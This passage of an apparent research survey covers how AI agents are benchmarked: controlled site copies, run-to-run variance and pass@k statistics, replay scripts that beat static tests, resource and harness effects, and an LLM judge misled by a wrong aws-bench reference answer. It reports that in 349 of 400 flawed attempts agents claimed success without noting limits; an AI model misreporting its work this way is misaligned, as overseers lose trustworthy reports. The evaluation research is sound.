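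A changing copy adds ways for the test itself to go wrong, since a failure may mean that the change never happened or that the agent never received the page. EnvOS therefore uses scripts to confirm, before any agent starts, that the change takes effect, that the task can still be done and that the grader can tell good behaviour from bad. Afterwards, separate code re-checks the verdict from the saved evidence. The researchers tested this system on deliberately corrupted records. It accepted none of the 26 in one set, but in another set, made externally, it caught only 25 of 39, while simple checks of the logs caught 4.

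Kadu and colleagues show that testers can separate change from a live site's other features and study it in repeatable runs. Testers can only include changes they thought of, though, and both of the study's tasks run in one synthetic workplace.

### Installing real business software

Shi and colleagues address the complaint that copies are too simple with SaaS-Bench, which runs 23 open-source business applications on the tester's own machines. These are real programs for accounting, customer records, event tickets and other work, with their own logins, databases and rules. The researchers fix the software versions, fill the databases with plausible records and reset everything before each run. Of the 106 tasks, 99 involve at least two applications. Agents see a screenshot and the structure of each page, but they can't access the databases directly.

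One task shows what real software adds. The agent has to record invoices and a payment for a client company, Arcturus Digital, in the accounting program BigCapital, whose customer form accepts both companies and individuals. Claude Opus 4.6 entered the name of the client's contact, Elena Vasquez, along with the company's name. This created an individual customer, and the agent attached the invoices and payment to it. A balance report then showed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected $55,000, which the agent took as proof that the work was correct.

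The checker found no company customer, so five checks failed and the agent lost 10 of the task's 33 points. A purpose-built copy might well have had a single box for the customer's name, in which case the agent would have passed. But a bookkeeper might call this one mistake instead of five, so a partial score depends partly on how the checks overlap.

In the May 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 43.9% of the weighted checks but completing only 4 of 106 tasks (3.8%). The researchers explain the gap with a calculation. If an agent passes each check with probability p, independently of the others, it passes all N with probability pᴺ. With p = 0.95 and N = 12, that is 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54. The principle is sound, but independence is a poor assumption here. With p = 0.44 and N = 12, the formula gives about 1 complete success in 19,000 attempts, far below the observed rate. Real checks tend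 to pass or fail together, as they did for Arcturus Digital, and some tasks are much easier than others.

Open-source programs can't replace every commercial service, but some vendors offer an option between a live site and a copy. *SCUBA*, a benchmark of 300 customer-management tasks, uses Salesforce's own sandbox environments, which are separate from a company's live records. Artificial Analysis came closer to live testing by having agents work in Microsoft's real Office website on files in a OneDrive folder. The tester can't inspect Microsoft's servers but can open the saved file, which is enough to grade the work. For infrastructure, the equivalent would be a spare account on a cloud provider's real console. Such accounts avoid most of the harm of live testing and give the tester reliable results to check, although the vendor can still redesign the page without warning.

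### What current agents score

The older tests are no longer very informative about the best agents. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, people score 72.4%. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) lists reported scores of 78.7% to 86.1% for four recent models. As of 7 August 2026, the best verified result on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) was 90.2%, from Intelligence-Indeed Agent.

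Real software doesn't necessarily make a test harder. On Artificial Analysis' 52 tasks in the Office website, three models scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Claude Opus 5.5 lost all its points on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. Across the seven models whose errors the firm audited, misreading the screen caused 48% to 100% of the lost points. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

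The firm also tested the models with code tools instead of the browser, and the top models scored two to three points higher at a half to a third of the cost. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 through the screen. A company whose monitoring software lets agents edit dashboards through structured tools therefore has little reason to make them use the screen.

Agents still struggle with long tasks, even on copies. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes for the original OSWorld. It uses 31 self-hosted websites, including email, banking and team chat, because live sites change their layouts, block automated visitors and have histories that nobody can reproduce.

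In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It must read the company's guidelines, match receipts in the email account to bank charges, and find employee details in an earlier report. A new email can arrive during the task and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask a simulated user, who knows only certain facts. An average task has about 27 checks, most of them on the final files and records. The next table shows results from the leaderboard kept by Steel, a vendor of browser tools.

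| Agent | Who ran it | Average share of checks passed | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Simular Sai | Simular, a co-author of the benchmark | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, on the offline subset | 72.6% | not listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% |
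| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab and collaborators, June 2026 | 54.8% | 20.6% |

Progress since June has been fast, but the table is a poor ranking because the August release of the benchmark changed both tasks and grading, and the companies ran different subsets with different settings. The order also depends on the measure, as Simular's agent scores higher than Snorkel's run of Claude Opus 5 on checks passed but lower on tasks completed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts only full completion. That measure is more useful to anyone who wants to hand over a whole task, since a reimbursement claim with the wrong amount is still wrong even if it passes 96% of the checks. Partial scores are better for seeing whether agents are improving. Using controlled copies of websites evidently doesn't make scores comparable unless everyone also runs the same version of the benchmark.

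Even on short tasks, agents score lower when they are graded on their steps as well as the result. *OSWorld-Pro* (Yi Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

### Speed on a screen that doesn't wait

The screen may change between an agent's screenshot and its click. Aggarwal and colleagues built cua-speedrun, a standard setup for timing agents, because existing benchmarks run on machines too different for anyone to compare agents' speeds across them. It gives every agent the same virtual machines and interface, and starts timing only when the agent receives its instruction.

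One of their experiments shows how the harness can affect what an agent sees. Most computer-use systems take 2 to 3 seconds to return a screenshot after sending an action, which happens to give menus time to open. The researchers cut this delay to between 2 and 28 milliseconds. In one run, GPT-6 Astra then opened a "Save As" window and received a screenshot taken before the window appeared. It took no further action until 5.8 seconds later, when it requested a second screenshot, which showed the window. The faster connection could therefore slow the whole task down, because the agent spent more time waiting and requesting new screenshots.

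More reasoning per step can also save time. On a selection of 50 OSWorld tasks, Gemini 3 Flash Preview took an average of 492 seconds at its lowest reasoning setting and 268 seconds at the middle one. At the lowest setting it used less reasoning per step but took 56 steps instead of 32.5, and many of them repeated actions that hadn't worked. The middle setting also raised its score from 33.6% to 57.6%.

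Agents with equal scores can differ greatly in speed. The open-weight model Kimi K3 matched GPT-6 Astra on those 50 tasks but took 4.4 times as long. A slow agent loses nothing on a copy that waits for it, but on a live site its session may expire or someone else may book the last seat.

Controlled copies that change during a task usually hide how slow an agent is. In EnvOS, the clinic moves the session when the agent requests the booking form, so slow and fast agents face the same change. This helps compare how carefully agents check, but it doesn't test their speed. OSWorld 2.0 has only six tasks in which the screen keeps changing between the agent's observations.

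Dong and colleagues suggest a way to measure speed that doesn't depend on the tester's hardware. If a button stays available for R chances to look and act, and the agent presses it on chance r, its slack is (R − r + 1)/R. An agent that presses the button on the fourth of five chances scores 0.4, and one that doesn't press it in time scores 0. They also suggest reporting how often agents miss deadlines in real time, because some deadlines, such as the expiry of a seat reservation, are set by the clock.

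### Running the same tasks in both places

None of these studies had the same agents do the same tasks on a live site and on a copy of it, so they can't show how much a copy leaves out. Testers could make this comparison with software that exists in both forms, such as GitLab, a service for managing code that anyone can use online or install on their own machines. A tester could open accounts on the live service, install a matching version and give every agent the same tasks in three settings: the plain copy, a copy with added pop-ups, expired logins and changes during the task, and the live site. All three would run in real time, so that slow agents were penalized for their delays.

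People would then have to review both passes and failures, without knowing whether each run used the live site or the copy, to remove the broken tasks and checker errors that Dong and colleagues found. Otherwise, a low score on the live site might only mean that CAPTCHAs blocked the agent. Repeating the live runs a few months later would show how quickly the tasks go out of date.

If the plain copy ranked the agents in the same order as the live site, testers could stop using live sites for software of this kind. If only the altered copy matched the live ranking, testers would need to build clutter and change into their copies, and they could find out which additions mattered by removing them one at a time. If neither matched, testers could examine the failures that occurred only on the live site to see what the copies still lacked.

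GitLab is easy to copy because its owner publishes the software. Testers can't install an airline's booking system, so a copy of that kind of site will always involve some guesswork. They could still use copies for most of the work and keep a small set of live tasks as a check. Each live task would have an expiry date, and a person would confirm on the day of the test that it can still be done.

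## How much of a score is due to the agent, and how much to chance, tools and setup

Shi and colleagues had one model attempt the same SaaS-Bench task three times, resetting the software to an identical state before each attempt. Its scores ranged from 0 to 67.9%, so a single run could have made the agent look useless or able to do most of the job. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) also found frequent swings when they ran five agent configurations five times each on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of the tasks moved between passing, partly passing and failing.

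Researchers disagree about what to do with this variation. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats it as measurement error. He splits each score into the model's average on that question and a random part, and recommends averaging repeated answers to shrink the random part. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) think operators need to know about the variation. They cite aviation and nuclear power, where engineers regard an unpredictable system as a liability even if it does well on average.

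Suppose two agents each succeed in 70% of their attempts at 20 repair tasks. The first always completes the same 14 tasks and never the other 6, while the second has a 70% chance on every task. An operator could safely give the first agent the 14 kinds of failure it can repair, but the second might fail at any task. Rabanser and colleagues measure this consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.16. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside a success rate.

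Both sides want testers to repeat their runs, so they disagree less than it seems. The average across runs is the right figure for deciding which agent does better overall. Someone deciding whether to let an agent change a cluster unattended also needs to know how consistently it succeeds at the same task.

### At least one success, or all of them

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and in all k with probability pass^k = pᵏ. At p = 0.7, pass@3 is 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% and pass^3 is 0.7³ = 34.3%, so a company could truthfully advertise the same agent with either number.

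Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate both measures from a limited number of attempts. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the usual estimators for N tasks with m attempts each, where cᵢ is the number of successes on task i and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

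Five attempts at a task form ten possible pairs. If an agent succeeds in three of the five, three pairs contain two successes and one contains two failures. The estimate of pass^2, the chance that two attempts both succeed, is therefore 0.3, and the estimate of pass@2, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 0.9. Squaring the success rate of 3/5 would give 0.36 for pass^2. This method gives too high a value on average, because overestimating the success rate raises its square more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

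The simple formulas also give wrong results when applied to an agent's overall success rate, because tasks differ in difficulty. The predictable agent above has a pass^3 of 70%, not the 34.3% the formula gives. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that agents have to fix. The model DeepSWE-preview, in a harness called R2E-Gym, succeeded in 34.4% of single attempts, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every bug had been equally hard for it, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. So it solved some bugs fairly dependably and had almost no chance on many others.

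Agents that work through a screen can be less reliable than you would expect from their average scores. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and every time on about 36%, so on roughly 42% it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

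They then tried to remove the causes one at a time. One possible cause is temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At temperature 0, two small models became more reliable and a third became less so, but the share of tasks each model solved in all three attempts was still below its average success rate. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because it changes the agent under test. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview in their own simple harness, nano-agent, its score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature 0 and still varied from run to run.

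Clearer instructions helped more. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to spell out what the checker would test, pass^3 for GPT-5 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Some of the agent's apparent unreliability therefore came from ambiguous tasks, which it interpreted differently from run to run. Whether to count this against the agent is debatable. The tester could have worded the tasks better, but engineers often send each other vague requests, and a good agent would ask what they meant.

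### Why 60 runs may be worth only 20

An agent that attempts 20 tasks three times each and succeeds in 36 of the 60 attempts scores 60%. The standard error is the typical distance between this score and the one the agent would get on an endless supply of similar tasks. If all 60 attempts were independent, it would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 60), or about 6.3 percentage points.

Suppose an agent attempts each of 20 tasks three times and succeeds in 60% of the attempts. The 60 attempts aren't independent, because attempts at an easy task tend to succeed together and attempts at a hard one tend to fail together. If they were independent, a 95% interval would run from about 48% to 72%. In the extreme case, every attempt at a given task has the same result, so the second and third attempts add no information. The tester then has only 20 observations, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 11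 points, and the interval runs from about 39% to 81%.

Real agents fall in between. Say this one passes 9 tasks three times out of three, 3 tasks twice, 3 tasks once and 5 tasks never, which makes 36 successes in 60 runs. To find the standard error, the tester can draw 20 tasks at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, and average their scores, always keeping a task's three results together. The tester repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages form the interval, and their standard deviation is the standard error, here about 9.3 points.

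The method works because each task's three results stay on one card. If a task always passes, its three passes are drawn or left out together, just as they would be if the tester had chosen different tasks. Drawing the 60 results individually would give the 6.3 points again. *Harness-Bench* (2026) uses this method with 2,000 draws and keeps each task's results for every harness and model on one card, so comparisons between them always use the same tasks.

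Miller thinks such resampling is unnecessary in simple cases. The tester can average the three results for each task and take the ordinary standard error of the 20 averages, which here gives 9.6 points. If several tasks share an application or a template, the tester also needs to group them. On one reading test with many questions per passage, grouping the questions by passage made the standard error three times as large.

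More attempts per task reduce the uncertainty in a score only up to a point. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, a second attempt at each cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Even unlimited attempts would cut it by only two thirds, and any further cut would require more tasks. This is a problem for live infrastructure tests, because someone must design and check a new failure for each new task. On SREGym's 90 problems, with three runs each, the standard error of Claude Code's 60.7% score could be anything from 3.0 to 5.1 points.

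Testers can compare two agents more precisely by giving both the same tasks and looking at the difference on each one. If the same tasks are hard for both agents, much of the uncertainty cancels out. But an improvement of two or three points between single runs could still easily be luck. Across the 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the best and worst of ten runs on the same 500 bugs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

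### A script that never looks at the screen

A test that never changes is also vulnerable to replay. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded a leading model's clicks and keystrokes whenever it completed a task, then used a script of about one megabyte to repeat them without reading the screen.

| Benchmark | Model that made the recordings | Model's success rate | Script's success rate |
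|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (96 of its 201 tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

On the first two benchmarks, the script did at least as well as the model it copied. To see why, suppose the model attempts a task k times, with probability p of success each time, and the script keeps one successful recording, if there is one. If the task always starts in the same state and responds in the same way, that recording will work again. The script then fails only if all k attempts failed, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so its expected success rate is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the model's pass@k. With three attempts by an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, the script would score 97.3%.

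D'Oro and colleagues object to reporting pass@k for computer-use agents. The measure comes from code generation, where a tester can run several candidate programs and keep one that works. An agent that sends money to the wrong person can't discard that attempt. In infrastructure, the objection depends on whether the agent can undo its mistakes. An agent that can check a repair and roll back a bad one gets some of the benefit of several tries, but it can't try again after deleting the only copy of a database.

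A test on a live system still has the weakness if the fault is always the same. In the cart failure described at the start, an agent could probably repair the shop every time by running a saved `kubectl` command that restores CART_ADDR, without reading any logs.

D'Oro and colleagues built DigiWorld so that a recording would be of little use. It has 15 purpose-built Android applications and 387 kinds of task, such as sending money to a contact. Each task can vary in the details of the request, the data already stored in the application, the visual theme and the agent's starting screen. Together these give more than 3.2 million combinations. Before any agent starts, programs check that each combination makes sense. For a request to send Alice $50, the account must hold at least $50, the stored records must agree with one another, and the payment must not already have been made. The script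 succeeded mainly on tasks like logging out, where the button is always in the same place.

Varying the environment also shows how sensitive an agent is to details that shouldn't matter. When only the visual theme changed, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate changed by an average of 16 points. Some of that is chance, because the researchers averaged the sizes of the changes regardless of direction, so random rises and falls couldn't cancel out.

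The extra variation makes the confidence intervals harder to compute, and D'Oro and colleagues start with the interval for a single combination and build up from there. The usual formula fails when an agent succeeds in all three attempts at a combination, because it gives 100% with no uncertainty. They use the Wilson score interval instead, which in this case runs from 44% to 100%. In simulations based on DigiWorld results with three attempts each, the usual 95% interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval contained it about 95% of the time.

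For the whole benchmark, they extend the card method to several levels, redrawing the tasks within each application, then the environment settings, then the individual attempts. They average the results within each application and then across applications. In a simulation, redrawing only the attempts produced 95% intervals that contained the true score 17% of the time. Redrawing the settings as well raised this to 56%, and adding the tasks raised it to 95%. They treat the 15 applications as a fixed set and never redraw them, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty about how the agent would do in other software, such as a company's own.

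They concluded that the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro wasn't meaningful because the models' intervals overlapped. Overlap is a weak test, though. Both models attempted the same kinds of task, so comparing them on each task would have been more precise.

### Memory and time limits

The score of an agent that runs commands also depends on the machine it runs on. Kubernetes lets testers guarantee a container a certain amount of memory and set a hard limit above which the system kills it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a test in which the company set both to the amount recommended for each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of command-line tasks. Any brief spike above that amount killed the container, and 5.8% of runs ended in an infrastructure error.

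Engineers at Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six settings, from these strict limits to no limits at all. As the limits were raised to three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1%, but the score didn't measurably change, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. When the limits were raised further and then removed, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the score rose by almost 4. The score with no limits was 6 points higher than under the strict ones.

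The last part of the gain came from agents using methods that the limits had ruled out. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing several large software packages. With little memory, the container crashes during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. Strict limits therefore favor agents that use few resources, while generous limits favor agents that use whatever they have, and both are reasonable things to measure.

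The effect of memory depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends doubting any lead of less than 3 points unless the setups are known to match. It found the same pattern in several of its own models but hasn't rigorously tested others, so it isn't known how often different limits would reverse a ranking.

Time limits also affect scores. On SREGym, noise often made Stratus exceed its 30-minute limit. Live infrastructure tests also have a second set of machines to specify, those that run the broken application. SREGym's retry storm starts only when the application is short of processor time, so the same settings might produce no failure on a larger cluster.

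### How finely the tools are divided

Designers can give an agent the same abilities through many small tools or a few large ones. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice with nine small models that run on local hardware. In one task, the agent secures a house for the night by locking the doors, turning on the cameras, checking a sensor and setting an alarm rule. With one tool per operation, this takes eight calls. With four broader tools, one of which puts a whole room into night mode, it takes three calls. With a single tool called "smart_home", it takes five, and the agent has to describe each operation in the arguments.

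The researchers ran 81 tasks of this kind three times with each set of tools and each model, for 8,748 runs in total.

| Tools offered | Tasks completed | Arguments correct | Runs with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10, one per operation | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4, grouped by kind of work | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2, one to read and one to change things | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1 for everything | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

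Eight of the nine models did best with four tools. Paschalides and colleagues credit the better arguments, but the four-tool version can also need fewer calls, as in the house example, which gives the agent fewer chances to go wrong. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Model size mattered less than one might expect. Llama 3.2, with 3.2 billion parameters, completed 58% of its tasks, while GPT-OSS, with 20.9 billion, completed 34%, mainly because more than half its runs ended in errors such as badly formed tool calls.

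The paper gives Llama's 58% an interval of 55% to 61%, which treats its 972 runs as independent. Those runs cover only 81 tasks, at temperature 0, with mock servers that always give the same replies, so many of the repeats probably had the same result and the true uncertainty is likely larger. The results also may not carry over to the strongest models, because those models make fewer formatting mistakes. Even so, a tester who connects two models to different sets of tools can't attribute the gap between their scores to the models.

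### Leads that disappear when the score is split up

An overall score also averages over different systems. Hu, Liu and Fu (*What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, 2026) examined three collections of recorded failures, including OpenRCA, and ran 16 programs that rank likely root causes, none of them language model agents, on 778 cases from 11 applications or traffic scenarios.

On the PetShop collection, the program RCD beat the program BARO by 13.5 points overall and won in three of the four traffic scenarios. In the heavy-traffic scenario, RCD got none of the 26 cases right and lost by 15.4 points, so a company with a busy website would have chosen the wrong program if it had relied on the overall score.

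Hu and colleagues compared each overall lead with its spread, the standard deviation of the lead across the systems in a collection. Of the 15 leads between published programs that were larger than their spread, 14 held on every system, while 6 of the 8 that were smaller reversed on at least one. This is a useful description, but much of the pattern follows from arithmetic. With three systems, a lead of more than about 1.2 times its spread can't reverse on any of them, and with four the limit is 1.5 times. Comparing a lead with its spread was a poor way to predict whether the lead would hold on another system. When the researchers left out one system and used the others to choose between programs, 4 of the 19 choices where the lead exceeded its spread were wrong, and so were 4 of the other 17.

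Scores can depend on which version of the data a diagnosis program reads, and on software errors. One collection includes two versions of the data for many cases, a large raw table and a smaller summary. Its documentation describes the summary, but its code reads the raw table. On the demonstration application Sock Shop, the diagnosis program CIRCA beats RCD by 31.5 points with the summary and loses to it by 9.6 points with the raw table. Elsewhere, an update to a software library removed a function that a diagnosis program relied on. The program caught the error and returned the table's columns in their original order, which the benchmark scored as its diagnosis.

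Scores can also leave out failed runs. A program called TraceRCA crashed on 17 of 90 cases and got 48 of the others right. Its score is 66% if only the cases it finished are counted, which matches the published figure, but 53% if all 90 are. Similarly, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure issues. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score 66.8% if the missing 23 counted as failures.

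Hu and colleagues warn that tests in which an agent queries a system may behave differently. But such tests have at least as many places where an error can go unnoticed, because they add tools, a harness and often a live cluster.

### A score belongs to a model and a harness together

Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment shows why a score shouldn't be credited to a model alone. They ran three models in each of two harnesses. Two of the models had these average scores:

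| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |

Devstral-2 scored twice as high as DeepSWE-preview in one harness and barely higher in the other. DeepSWE-preview did slightly better in R2E-Gym than in the other harness, possibly because its developers had trained it there.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, describes a standard way to divide such differences into a model effect, a harness effect and an interaction. It also separates out the variation between repeated runs. The model effect is how far a model's average across harnesses lies from the overall average, and the harness effect is how far a harness's average across models lies from it. The interaction is what remains, and it measures how well a particular model suits a particular harness. In the four averages above, the model accounts for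 39% of the variation, the harness for 24% and the interaction for 37%.

Larger studies usually find that the model matters more than the harness. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) tested coding agents built from ten models and ten harnesses. It attributed 81% of the variation in ability to the model, 14% to the harness and 5% to the pairing, although the harness's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. These results depend on which models and harnesses are sampled. Including weak models alongside strong ones makes the model look more important, but when a company is choosing between two leading models of similar ability, the harness can decide which agent performs better.

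The best harness also changes with the model and the task. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found no average difference between three harnesses across seven models on a set of hard tasks, but one harness beat another by 14 points when both ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), GPT did not get its highest score with Codex, OpenAI's own harness, on any of three benchmarks. On Cloud-OpsBench's recordings, by contrast, GLM-5.1 did better with Codex than with a simple harness.

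Some of these gaps may have little to do with the design of the harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Devstral-2's poor result in R2E-Gym could have a similar cause. Checking this would require reading the trajectories, not just the scores, to see whether the model failed to fix the bugs or failed to format its tool calls correctly.

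*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) suggests separating the model's effect from the harness's by testing at least two models, each in at least two harnesses, with the same tasks, environment, grading and stopping rules. Four combinations are enough to reveal a reversal like the one above, but far too few to estimate how large harness effects are in general.

### What a report has to state

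Two scores are comparable only if a reader can check that the conditions matched. For an agent that operates infrastructure, a report needs to state:

- the exact model, its temperature and reasoning settings, and the version of the harness, including its instructions and how it shortens long results;
- the tools, with their descriptions and permissions, since one broad tool and ten narrow ones make different tests;
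- the version of the benchmark and its grader, the tasks attempted, and how the score treats crashes, timeouts and tasks that never ran;
- the guaranteed and maximum memory and processor time, for both the agent's machine and the system it works on, along with the time limit;
- how the tester reset the system between attempts, what varied from one attempt to the next, and the dates of any live runs;
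- the number of attempts per task, whether the score is an average, pass@k or pass^k, and whether the interval treats tasks or single attempts as independent;
- the results for each application or kind of failure, including the worst one.

A company choosing between two finished products should let each use its own harness and tools, because it would be buying them along with the model. But it can't conclude from the scores that one product has the better model.

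The most useful thing to publish is the result of every attempt at every task. With these results, readers can compute pass^k, compare two agents task by task and leave out the kinds of failure that don't concern them. Hu and colleagues checked 21 papers on automated diagnosis, and none had published these results for every method in its main comparison.

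## How to grade an agent's answer, query or dashboard

Publishing every result only helps if each one is correctly marked as a pass or a failure. That is hard when an agent's work is a written explanation, a number from a monitoring system or an edited graph. In the cart failure, one agent might report that CART_ADDR is missing, and another that the front end has lost its connection to the cart service. Both are true, but an engineer could act on the first report immediately, while an engineer with only the second would still have to find out why the connection failed.

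Testers grade such answers in four ways. The simplest is to compare the agent's answer with stored labels, such as the name of the faulty service. The second is to have an LLM judge, a language model used as a grader, compare the agent's text with a reference answer. The third is to give the judge a checklist of specific questions. The fourth is to check what the agent claimed or saved against the system itself.

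### Labels and reference answers

Matching labels needs no language model and gives the same result every time. It works well if each failure has one correct label, but Clark and colleagues found that labels are often ambiguous or overlap, so benchmarks reject correct diagnoses. The missing CART_ADDR could count as a missing environment variable, a misconfiguration or a connection failure, and a program that stores only one of these labels will reject the other two. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem in Cloud-OpsBench by giving agents the list of permitted labels. ITBench scores diagnoses using detailed graphs of how each failure spreads. Clark and colleagues think drawing such graphs by hand is too slow and error-prone for a large benchmark.

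An LLM judge can recognise the same diagnosis in different words. Amazon's cloud business relies heavily on this in aws-bench, a research preview it released in July (AWS, 2026). Each task has a question, a reference answer and cloud resources in a known state. The tasks include investigating problems, troubleshooting and building infrastructure.

According to InfoQ's *AWS Releases Aws-Bench to Evaluate Agents on Cloud Tasks*, Aws-Bench sets up each scenario in real but disposable AWS accounts, and the agent works from an isolated container with limited credentials. Fresh accounts avoid leftovers from earlier runs, which AWS warns can cause false passes and random failures. An LLM judge grades the answer for most tasks, but for some a program checks the live account at the end. AWS published no scores at launch.

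### A wrong reference answer in aws-bench

A judge that compares an answer with a reference depends on the reference being right. *I Looked into Why Kiro CLI Failed After Answering with Steps* (2026), published in August by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, describes an outside check of one of aws-bench's 134 tasks. Classmethod had 17 models attempt the task three times each, which gave 51 answers.

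The task concerns CloudFormation, an AWS service that creates and updates a group of resources, called a stack, from a template. This stack contains two functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. Each function has an alias, a name that points to one version of it. Classmethod's *I Tried the aws-bench Diagnostic Tasks with Almost Zero AWS Costs* (2026) prints the setup code, which points the aliases at versions 593 and 268. Neither version exists, so the update fails. CloudFormation normally undoes a failed update (a rollback), but the setup code turns this off. The stack therefore stops in the UPDATE_FAILED state, which the code confirms before the agent starts.

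The agent has read-only access and has to explain what went wrong and how to continue the deployment. The reference answer correctly identifies the version numbers in the template as the cause. Its remedy is to run `continue-update-rollback` with the two aliases listed in `--resources-to-skip`.

According to AWS's manual page for *continue-update-rollback*, the command resumes a rollback that has failed, so the stack must be in the UPDATE_ROLLBACK_FAILED state, which this stack was not in. The command can skip only resources that failed during a rollback, and here no rollback had begun. An operator could instead use AWS's *rollback-stack* command, which returns a stack from UPDATE_FAILED to its last stable state, or correct the template and run the update again with automatic rollback still off.

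The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, received the agent's answer, the reference answer and a general set of grading rules, but no information about the stack. One rule was to fail any fix that wouldn't work, which the judge had no way to check. Classmethod later searched all 51 answers for the two permitted commands and compared the results with the judge's verdicts:

| Judge's verdict | Answer includes a permitted command | Answer includes none | Total |
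|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Fail | 8 | 31 | 39 |

Ten of the 12 passing answers proposed no step that the documentation allows for a stack in UPDATE_FAILED. Claude Opus 4.5 passed all three times by giving the command from the reference answer. In one failing answer, Claude Opus 5 explained that `continue-update-rollback` doesn't apply to a stack in that state and recommended the permitted steps instead. In practice, the judge was matching on the option `--resources-to-skip`, which appeared in 11 of the 12 passing answers and none of the 39 failing ones.

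A comment in the benchmark's code says the stack ends in UPDATE_ROLLBACK_FAILED, and the reference answer would be reasonable for that state. Classmethod suggests that the answer's author may have assumed it, but calls this speculation.

The check covers only one task, so the other 133 may be sound. Classmethod also used a reduced setup, with one existing AWS account and its own judge instead of the official one, so the official benchmark might pass a different number of answers. These changes don't explain the error, because both the reference answer and the code that breaks the stack come from AWS. The count of workable answers is less certain, because Classmethod searched the text for two commands, which misses any answer that describes a permitted step in other words, and didn't run them. AWS doesn't appear to have announced a correction by early December 2026, though it may have changed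 the task in its public repository.

The same judge did well when the reference answer was right. In Classmethod's *I Checked Why the Pass/Fail Results Differed Across 17 Kiro CLI Models* (2026), agents had to explain why a network's traffic records seemed to go to several places. The records went to only one place, but two unused log groups had misleading names. The judge passed only the 22 of 51 answers that named both decoys, and Classmethod's review overturned none of its verdicts. Six of the failures resulted from the reduced setup, because the account already held an unrelated log group with a similar name and the agents reported that one. The official setup avoids this by using a clean account.

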